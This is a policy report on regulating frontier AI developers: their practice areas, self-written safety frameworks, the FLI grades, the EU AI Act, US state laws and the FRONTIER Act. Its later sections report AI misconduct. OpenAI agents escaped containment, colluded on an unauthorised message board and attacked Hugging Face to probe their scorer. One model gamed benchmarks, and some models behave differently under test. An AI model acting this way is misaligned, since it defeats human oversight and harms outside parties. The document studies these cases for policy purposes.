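# Can a newly empowered regulator reform frontier AI developers' practices in many areas at once?

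## What would the regulator have to change?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta, xAI, the French firm Mistral and the Chinese firms Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai compete with them or have recently done so. Their newest models write software, operate computers and work through long tasks with little human direction, and some of that ability is dangerous. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, that its model Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

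For most of the industry's short history, each developer decided for itself how to test and guard its frontier models and when to release them. Governments are now giving regulators some power over those decisions, or proposing to. A regulator could change developers' practices one at a time or try to change many at once. Whether the second approach is feasible depends a good deal on what those practices are.

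### Rules, procedures and practices

A regulator can fairly easily get a company to adopt a rule on paper. The rule becomes a documented procedure once the company has decided who carries it out, what steps they follow and what records they keep. Practice has changed only when engineers and managers routinely work differently, even when a launch is late and the procedure is inconvenient.

Anthropic's first safety policy, of September 2023, for example, required tests of dangerous capabilities every three months. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists the problems it found when it reviewed its own compliance after a year. The latest round of tests had finished three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. In one field, the tests did not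 establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that these problems posed minimal risk, which may well be right. Still, an inspector who read only the policy would have found nothing wrong, and one who also checked the dates would have found only the delay, surely the least important item on the list. Only an inspector who could examine the tests themselves, and who knew what a good test looks like, would have noticed that they might understate what the model could do.

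Sometimes the obstacle is technical rather than a lack of staff discipline. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company rewrote the document in October 2026 and conceded that its current models do not yet fully reflect it. An order with a deadline would do little to close that gap, because OpenAI is still exploring training methods that might help.

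### Eight practice areas

A regulator may seek to change about eight practice areas in a developer's work: risk assessment and testing, security of models, containment and monitoring of AI agents, internal use of models, release decisions, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and board oversight together with outside audit. The boundaries between these areas are a matter of convenience.

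In risk assessment and testing, developers try to find out whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose stated goal is to reduce large-scale risks from technology, convenes a panel of experts to grade what companies do. In the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the panel found no data from xAI on how well its models can do AI research, and no procedure at xAI for linking worrying test results to deployment decisions. The regulator would ask xAI to run the missing tests and decide beforehand which results stop a release.

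Security mainly means protecting model weights, the numbers that hold what a model has learned, because anyone who copies them has the model. In 2024 Anthropic described a set of controls that included ending standing high-level access. Under these controls, an employee who needs the weights gives a reason, gets approval, confirms with a hardware device and receives temporary access with the fewest permissions needed. A regulator could ask every frontier developer to do the same.

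Agents, meaning models that act through software tools over many steps, pose a containment problem. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company rebuilt its research systems. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it now trains frontier models with no live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. That figure gives some idea of what a regulator would be asking of competitors that have not had a similar breach.

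Internal use deserves separate treatment because a developer's staff use a model before the public does. The panel convened by the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use, rather than afterwards as it had been doing. By November, OpenAI was describing a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use. If the review works as described, OpenAI has made the change the panel recommended.

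Whether a release goes ahead depends on who has the authority to block it. OpenAI's leadership can override the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, and the panel could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. The panel proposes abolishing OpenAI's override. A regulator might settle for less, such as requiring a written explanation each time leadership uses it.

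For incident reporting, a regulator might need to change only one verb. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to telling its board promptly when a staff report of non-compliance proves well founded and involves a material safety risk, and says the company "may" also notify the public. A regulator would want a rule that the company must inform the authority within a fixed time.

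Whistleblower protection shows the gap between written policy and practice more clearly than any other area. Meta's policy earned reasonable marks from the Future of Life Institute, but Meta was also enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise the company. The useful reform is for Meta to stop enforcing such agreements against people who raise safety concerns, since more policy text would add little.

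Finally, the regulator would have to change board oversight and outside audits. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the company's assessment of its own risks, and the board learns of it afterwards. About once a year, an outside firm reviews compliance with the policy, but the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A regulator could require auditors to also check whether the safeguards work. Anthropic and OpenAI have partly invited this. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, the heads of both companies said in September 2026 that they supported outside evaluators with "employee-like access".

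### Rules that developers write for themselves

A new regulator will find many rules already in place. Most of the leading Western developers have published a safety framework, a plan that identifies severe risks and ties safeguards to them. Anthropic published the first, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar (*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on these frameworks, but developers still largely design their own and can rewrite them.

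Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is the best example. Version 2.2 opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment.

The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and keep a public roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. The more demanding measures, such as security roughly strong enough to stop a state's hackers from stealing model weights, are now recommendations to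 the industry. Anthropic still commits to delaying development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model. The delay would last until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The company's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses and the rest carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research. Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, report a further reason. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. They first reacted negatively to the rewrite, but came to think that candour about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not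 have kept. They point out that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards, but also that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

Accounts differ on how binding the old pledge was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had flagged that it might, though he grants that it was easy to get a more binding impression. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. For a regulator, the more important point is that on either account the commitment lasted only as long as the company kept agreeing to it.

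Version 3.4, Anthropic's fifth version in under five months, took effect on 8 July. Not all the revisions loosen the policy. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which shares oversight of the company with the board, to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. But Anthropic can loosen or tighten the policy without the consent of anyone outside its own governance. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the voluntary system as having begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

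### How the developers compare

The Future of Life Institute's index is the most recent broad comparison of developers' practices. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. They organized the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the results on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

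| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
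| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The top three companies score best on telling the public what they do and worst on existential safety, which covers their plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. Some of that pattern probably comes from the method, since reviewers can only grade what they can see. The institute concedes that it cannot verify the companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also cannot assess what companies spend on protecting model weights, so one of the eight practice areas is largely ungraded. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit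 the development of superintelligence, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute.

Even so, the spread between companies is too wide to be an artefact. The panel thinks Mistral should first publish a full safety framework. It wants Anthropic, which has a comparatively detailed framework, to replace qualitative thresholds with numerical ones. A regulator that issued the same order to both would be asking Mistral to build a system and Anthropic to make small adjustments to one it already has.

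Changes in scores over time are harder to interpret than scores in a single year. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and three other universities compile, fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between 2024 and 2025. But the researchers had added indicators and new companies, so an unknown part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The index also measures only what companies disclose, so a developer could score well by publishing everything about a weak safeguard.

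### What would count as success

Four questions help in judging whether a regulator has achieved anything. Do people inside the company now do something different? Has someone outside the company, with enough access to know, verified the change? Has the risk gone down? Does the change last once the regulator's attention has moved elsewhere or a rival has launched a better model?

OpenAI's isolation of its training systems shows how the answers can differ. OpenAI says it has changed the practice. To verify that, an outsider would need to inspect the network and attempt an escape. Because the worst outcomes are rare or have never happened, the risk itself has to be judged by proxies, such as how often OpenAI's models succeed when the company sets them to break out. Nobody can know yet whether the isolation will last.

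Direct measurements of how models behave offer another proxy, and they do not track company ratings very closely. A single C for Google, for example, would not reveal its models' strong result on one test and weak result on another. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarises both results, which come from a set of 17 benchmarks run by the start-up Gray Swan. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it processes, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was among the worst for exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task, which it did in 62.8% of cases, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

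A developer can also change its practices thoroughly without reducing the risk, and testing is the obvious example. Some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), so a developer that doubles its testing may only gain more reassurance. A badly chosen requirement can also do harm. Anthropic says that its original three-month testing interval pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly, and it lengthened the interval to six months. The company has an interest in saying so, but the problem is familiar, and a regulator that counted completed tests would have given the worse arrangement a higher rating.

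Reducing risk in one place can also leave or increase it elsewhere. A developer that delays a public release while its own staff keep using the model reduces the danger from public use but not from internal use. Risk can also shift between companies if customers and researchers leave a developer that has slowed down for one that has not. This is close to Anthropic's argument for dropping its pledge. The argument is convenient for Anthropic, but a regulator with power over only some frontier developers would have to take it seriously.

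## Who could order these changes?

Several authorities have some legal power over frontier developers, or may soon get it. They differ in which practice areas they cover and in what they can see, order and punish. The European Union's AI Office has the broadest powers in force. California can punish a developer that breaks its own published commitments, and New York will be able to from January 2027, but neither has much control over what those commitments contain. The most ambitious American proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would let a cabinet secretary suspend a model in an emergency, but it is still some way from becoming law.

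### Europe's AI Office

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. The Act's duties for these providers began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. For models already on the market when the duties began, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

The heaviest duties apply to models with what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold that American legislators use. The Act itself requires the provider to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model and its hardware secure, and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. Board oversight is covered mostly by a code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with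 the Act.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and answers from a provider. If these do not settle whether the provider complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model through the provider's interface or the source code, and appoint independent experts to help. The Commission could therefore check what a model can do if it suspected that the company's tests understated the model's capabilities.

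Under Article 93 the Commission can tell a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose these fines for withholding documents or refusing access, as well as for breaching the duties themselves. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

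The main gap is internal use. The Act applies to models that a company puts on the European market, so it mostly doesn't cover models that only the developer's own staff use. The Commission can also bar a model from Europe, but it has no power elsewhere, so the developer could go on training the model and selling it in the United States.

### The American states

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. All of them must publish a report with each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the office regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The law also protects employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. On paper,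 SB 53 covers more of the eight practice areas than the EU AI Act does.

The state has much less power to act on what it learns. Its attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for the heavier duties. A developer also writes its own framework and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The law required the company to explain the change but gave nobody the power to block it. California has since added SB 813 and AB 1405, which concern verification and auditing by outside private bodies.

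New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but cuts the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. The attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also has a law, SB 315, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act groups with the California and New York laws as closely related statutes on frontier safety.

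Not every state that tried has succeeded. Utah's HB 286 would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. A House committee approved it unanimously. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House then told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the bill, plans to bring it back.

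### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to open a confidential channel for incident reports and to write rules on minimum requirements for safety frameworks, the licensing of private verifiers, and which changes to a model or framework count as significant. The bill creates the post in its list of definitions and authorises no budget for it, apart from fees to cover the cost of registering developers.

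The duties grow with the size of the company. Any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, and normally send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period, would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses to check a developer's practices.

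The auditor would check whether the company follows its framework, much as Anthropic's outside reviewer does now. The verifier would judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough, which is harder and more useful. But the bill's standard for "good enough" is fairly generous. A model passes if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass despite carrying a good deal of risk.

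The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's training, release or internal use of a model if that activity presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident would have to involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

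A provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and would last at most 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on new findings. Before the final order, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. Breaking an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison. The order would also apply to later versions of the model, including new models that learn in substantial part from its outputs.

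These powers go well beyond the AI Office's, particularly on internal use. But the same part of the bill makes the emergency order the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. A Secretary unwilling to issue one could leave the rest of the government unable to restrict a model on those grounds.

Most of the changes a regulator would want address problems more serious than late paperwork but short of imminent catastrophe, and the bill is vague about these. Suppose a verifier finds that a developer protects its model weights poorly. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the verifier's recommendations. The verifier would then give an opinion on whether this response is adequate, and the Under Secretary would receive both the response and the opinion. The bill itself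 does not oblige the developer to carry out the recommendations, although the Under Secretary's rules could specify when corrective action is mandatory. Whether the Under Secretary could reform security, agent containment or internal testing would depend heavily on what those rules required.

The Under Secretary's power over safety frameworks is similarly uncertain. The sponsors' summary says that frameworks must meet the Under Secretary's minimum requirements, but the section of the bill that imposes the duty lists its own requirements and never mentions the Under Secretary's. This is probably a drafting mistake, but a developer's lawyers could argue that only the listed requirements apply. The Under Secretary could also raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, so the bill would still not cover a dangerous model that was trained cheaply.

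Whistleblower protection is missing altogether, though the sponsors' June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, had a title on it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls that title the draft's "best-thought-out provision" because it covered the whole industry and employees could not sign away their rights under it.

Other supporters of the bill want amendments too. In a statement on Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) calls the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but wants changes to the auditing provisions. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) takes a similar position in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

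### After the November elections

The bill is at an early stage. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent it to two committees on 23 July. If both chambers don't pass it before this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop further AI with people doing little of the work. She released a summary on 19 November but not the full text.

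Trahan will have more allies in January, when Democrats take over both chambers with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will be able to pass a bill through the House without Republican help. But 56 seats is four short of the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a presidential veto, so losing Obernolte would matter. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees openings for bipartisan legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain.

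Anthropic has given members of Congress its own draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes as early and private. The bill would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would review each company regularly and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger.

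The draft's triggers for halting a model are close to the FRONTIER Act's, but the procedure is different. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, whereas under the House bill the Secretary acts first and the courts become involved later. Requiring a judge's approval protects a developer against a mistaken or political order, and Anthropic, as a likely target, has an obvious interest in that protection. It would also delay action in an emergency. The length of the delay would depend on how fast the court moved and whether the department could quickly assemble a convincing technical case.

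Other ideas are less developed. OpenAI has published a blueprint, and Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. Another proposal is for a watchdog modeled on FINRA, which writes rules for American brokers, examines them and fines them. Brokers fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. FINRA has power because federal law makes most brokers join. An AI version would lack that power if developers could decline to join or leave after a bad inspection.

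### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has this weakness. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

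The accord is voluntary and rests on no statute. Whoever oversees it cannot use it to demand a document, order a change or impose a fine, and any company can stop complying. At most, a company that falsely told customers it was following the accord might violate existing law against deceiving consumers. Some signatories may well change their boards and hire auditors because of the accord, but they would do so by choice or under political pressure, and a regulator would have nothing to enforce if they later changed their minds.

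| Authority | Practice areas | Can see | Can order | Can punish | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office (EU AI Act) | Testing, security, incident reporting; some governance through the code of practice | Documents, answers and the model itself | Compliance, risk reduction, withdrawal from the EU market | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
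| California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services (SB 53) | Most areas, including internal use and whistleblowers | Published frameworks, incident reports, summaries of internal risk | Little beyond publishing, reporting and keeping to the framework | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's attorney general and Department of Financial Services (RAISE Act) | Similar to California's | Published frameworks, incident reports | Similar to California's | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Starts 1 January 2027 |
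| US Commerce Department (FRONTIER Act) | Most areas, but not whistleblowers | Incident reports, risk summaries, unredacted reports from verifiers | Minimum standards, extra assessments, suspension in an emergency | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for breaking an emergency order | Bill in committee; rewrite under way |
| None (White House Accord) | Internal controls, outside audit, board oversight | What companies volunteer | Nothing | Nothing | Signed 29 September 2026 |

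### Federal law against state law

Congress has to decide in any federal law what happens to existing state laws. Overriding them is called preemption, and it is the main reason a federal bill appeals to much of the industry.

So far the federal government has tried to override state AI laws without a statute. Trump's Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override some state laws. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President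 or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Congress does have the power, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill.

The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against it. The FRONTIER Act is narrower, but it has no end date. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers only in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. It would leave alone laws on children, on deployers and users of AI, and on what state governments buy. The sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of what the clause is aimed at, so it may cover existing laws despite the word "new".

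The override also has no start date, so it would presumably take effect when the bill became law. Developers would then have another year to publish their federal frameworks, and the verifiers would come later still. California's frameworks could lose their legal force up to a year before federal ones replaced them. AVERI wants state laws to stand until the federal substitutes are ready. The LessWrong essay also warns that if a court struck down the federal disclosure duties, the override could stay in place permanently without them. Adding a sentence that makes the override depend on those duties would prevent this.

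Under Trahan's rewrite, the override would apply only to weaker state laws, and more protective ones would stand. But a court could not easily decide whether California's law is more protective overall than the House bill. California gives developers five times as long to report an incident, but it also protects whistleblowers, which the bill does not. The court would probably have to compare the two provision by provision.

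Industry responds that a federal floor would leave companies with the patchwork of state laws they have now. At a December panel, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, said the real question was whether the country has a harmonised approach, and warned that states could define AI products differently (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Butler wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states.

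CCIA's chief economist estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind. For frontier safety laws alone, the burden of inconsistent rules looks manageable. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both use a threshold of 10^26 operations, and a company that can report an incident to New York in 72 hours can report it to California in 15 days. Schruers says that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. That is plausible for state AI laws in general, but it hardly applies to laws that exempt almost everyone except a few very rich companies.

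### The case against a new regulator

Some opponents of state laws also object to creating a federal regulator. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 advises Congress not to create a new rulemaking body for AI. It recommends relying on existing agencies, which already know their sectors, and on industry-led standards. The aim is a "minimally burdensome national standard". Schruers welcomed the framework and added that rules too restrictive for the risk could invite legal challenge.

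This argument has some merit, because a medical regulator knows more about a diagnostic tool than a new AI office would, and a broad AI agency could easily spend its time on uses that others already police. Opponents can also point out that the catastrophes these bills describe have not happened. Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents the leading developers have recently disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. A regulator that set detailed rules now would have little evidence about which ones prevent such harm, and might legally require methods that soon become outdated.

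The argument about existing agencies is stronger for products than for developers' internal practices. No sector regulator is responsible for checking how OpenAI isolates its training systems or who at Google DeepMind can stop a release. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors have largely answered the worry about small firms by tying the duties to computing power and spending. One sponsor, the Florida Republican Scott Franklin, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill concerns only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. The worry about premature rules is harder to dismiss, since the Under Secretary would have just 180 days to write the first ones.

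## Why change several practices together?

The main reason for a regulator to address several practices in its first rules is that some practices do little good without others. For example, a test that reveals a dangerous ability is of little use at a company where nobody has the authority to delay the launch.

### Practices that need each other

Economists call two practices complementary when each is worth more if the other is also in place. In *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, Milgrom and Roberts (1990) used a model of such practices to explain why manufacturers were moving from mass production to the flexible production of many goods. Flexible machines are worth more to a firm that changes its products often, and they make changing products cheaper, so it makes sense to adopt both.

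Let V(a, b) be the value of a firm's results, where a is 1 if the firm has adopted the first practice and 0 if it hasn't, and b is defined the same way for the second. The practices are complementary if V(1,1) − V(0,1) is greater than V(1,0) − V(0,0), meaning that the first practice adds more when the firm already has the second. Milgrom and Roberts's method works even when choices are all or nothing and when a half-finished reform is worse than both the old system and the new one.

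Suppose a developer stops a danger only if its staff detect it, they escalate it to someone with authority, and that person acts. If each step succeeds half the time, independently of the others, the developer stops 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 of all dangers. Raising one step's success rate to 0.9 increases this to 0.225, a gain of 0.1. Raising all three rates to 0.9 increases it to 0.729, a gain of 0.604, which is about twice the 0.3 that the three single gains add up to.

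A manager who judges each reform on its own will therefore undervalue it. Say that stopping every danger is worth 100 and each reform costs 15. One reform gains 10, and any two gain 28 but cost 30, so neither option is worth doing. All three gain about 60 and cost 45. If three department heads each weighed up their own reform, all of them would turn it down, and no two of them would gain enough by acting together, so someone has to plan all three. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Matrix of Change* credits Milgrom and Roberts with the general result that interactions between practices can make it impossible to introduce a complex new system if each part of an organisation decides for itself.

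Normally the chief executive would coordinate these changes, since they know the company far better than a regulator does. But the company bears only part of the harm if a model causes a disaster. If a set of reforms costs 45 and is worth 60 to the public but only 20 to the company, the company would reasonably refuse it. A regulator therefore has a reason to step in and, because the reforms are complementary, to ask for the whole set.

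The example assumes that all three steps are equally weak. If detection and action already succeed 90% of the time and escalation only 10%, the developer stops about 8% of dangers, and raising escalation alone to 90% brings that to 73%. One well-chosen order would then achieve as much as the full bundle. But the regulator would have to know which step was weak, and it is unlikely to learn that from a published safety framework. Complementarity is also a reason to complete all the reforms, but not necessarily to start them all on the same day.

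### Safeguards that back each other up

The arithmetic reverses when any one of several safeguards is enough to prevent the harm. If three independent safeguards each fail half the time, the chance that all of them fail is again 0.125. Improving one so that it fails only a tenth of the time cuts this to 0.025, and improving all three in the same way cuts it to 0.001. The first improvement lowers the chance by 0.1, about 80% of the total reduction, the second by 0.02 and the third by 0.004. A regulator with few staff would do better to get one safeguard working well at every developer than to perfect all three at one of them.

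But if the harm would be catastrophic, a 0.025 chance of total failure may still be far too high, and each further reform divides it by five. The safeguards also may not be independent. If one danger in ten can defeat all three, perhaps because they rely on the same software, the chance of total failure can't fall below 0.1 however good each safeguard becomes. The most useful reform would then be to make the safeguards more independent.

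Developers' practices are connected in both ways. Testing and release decisions form a chain. So does much of the protection of model weights, because closing one way in does little good if an intruder can use another. Whistleblower protection and incident reporting partly back each other up, since an employee can tell the regulator what the company left out of its reports. Containment and monitoring back each other up too, but monitoring is itself a chain of detection, escalation and action.

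With that last combination, a narrow reform can work better than a broader one. Suppose containment holds half the time, and monitoring catches 12.5% of the dangers that escape it. About 44% of dangers then get through. Raising all three steps of monitoring to 90% reliability reduces this to about 14%, while raising containment alone to 90% reduces it to about 9%. Making all four improvements reduces it to less than 3%. The obvious weakness in this example is the assumption that anyone can make containment 90% reliable against models that are good at finding unknown flaws.

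### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during ExploitGym, an internal evaluation of how well models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a board OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of these then joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

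The test was part of the problem. OpenAI's technical report says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Many of these were probably impossible, and the agents had no good way to give up.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. It acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a security incident in early July needed this information, but they did not know about the board or understand why the communication mattered.

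On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and identified the improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. This time people with some responsibility for the problem knew about it and chose not to act.

On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had compromised an internal service. They took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they knew about, which was a reasonable response to an ordinary security problem. But they did not yet understand that agents were cooperating across separate tasks. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

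A reporting rule depends on detection at least as much as on its deadline. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, and its staff made the connection the next day. A duty to report incidents within 72 hours would have made no difference during the attack, because OpenAI did not know it had anything to report.

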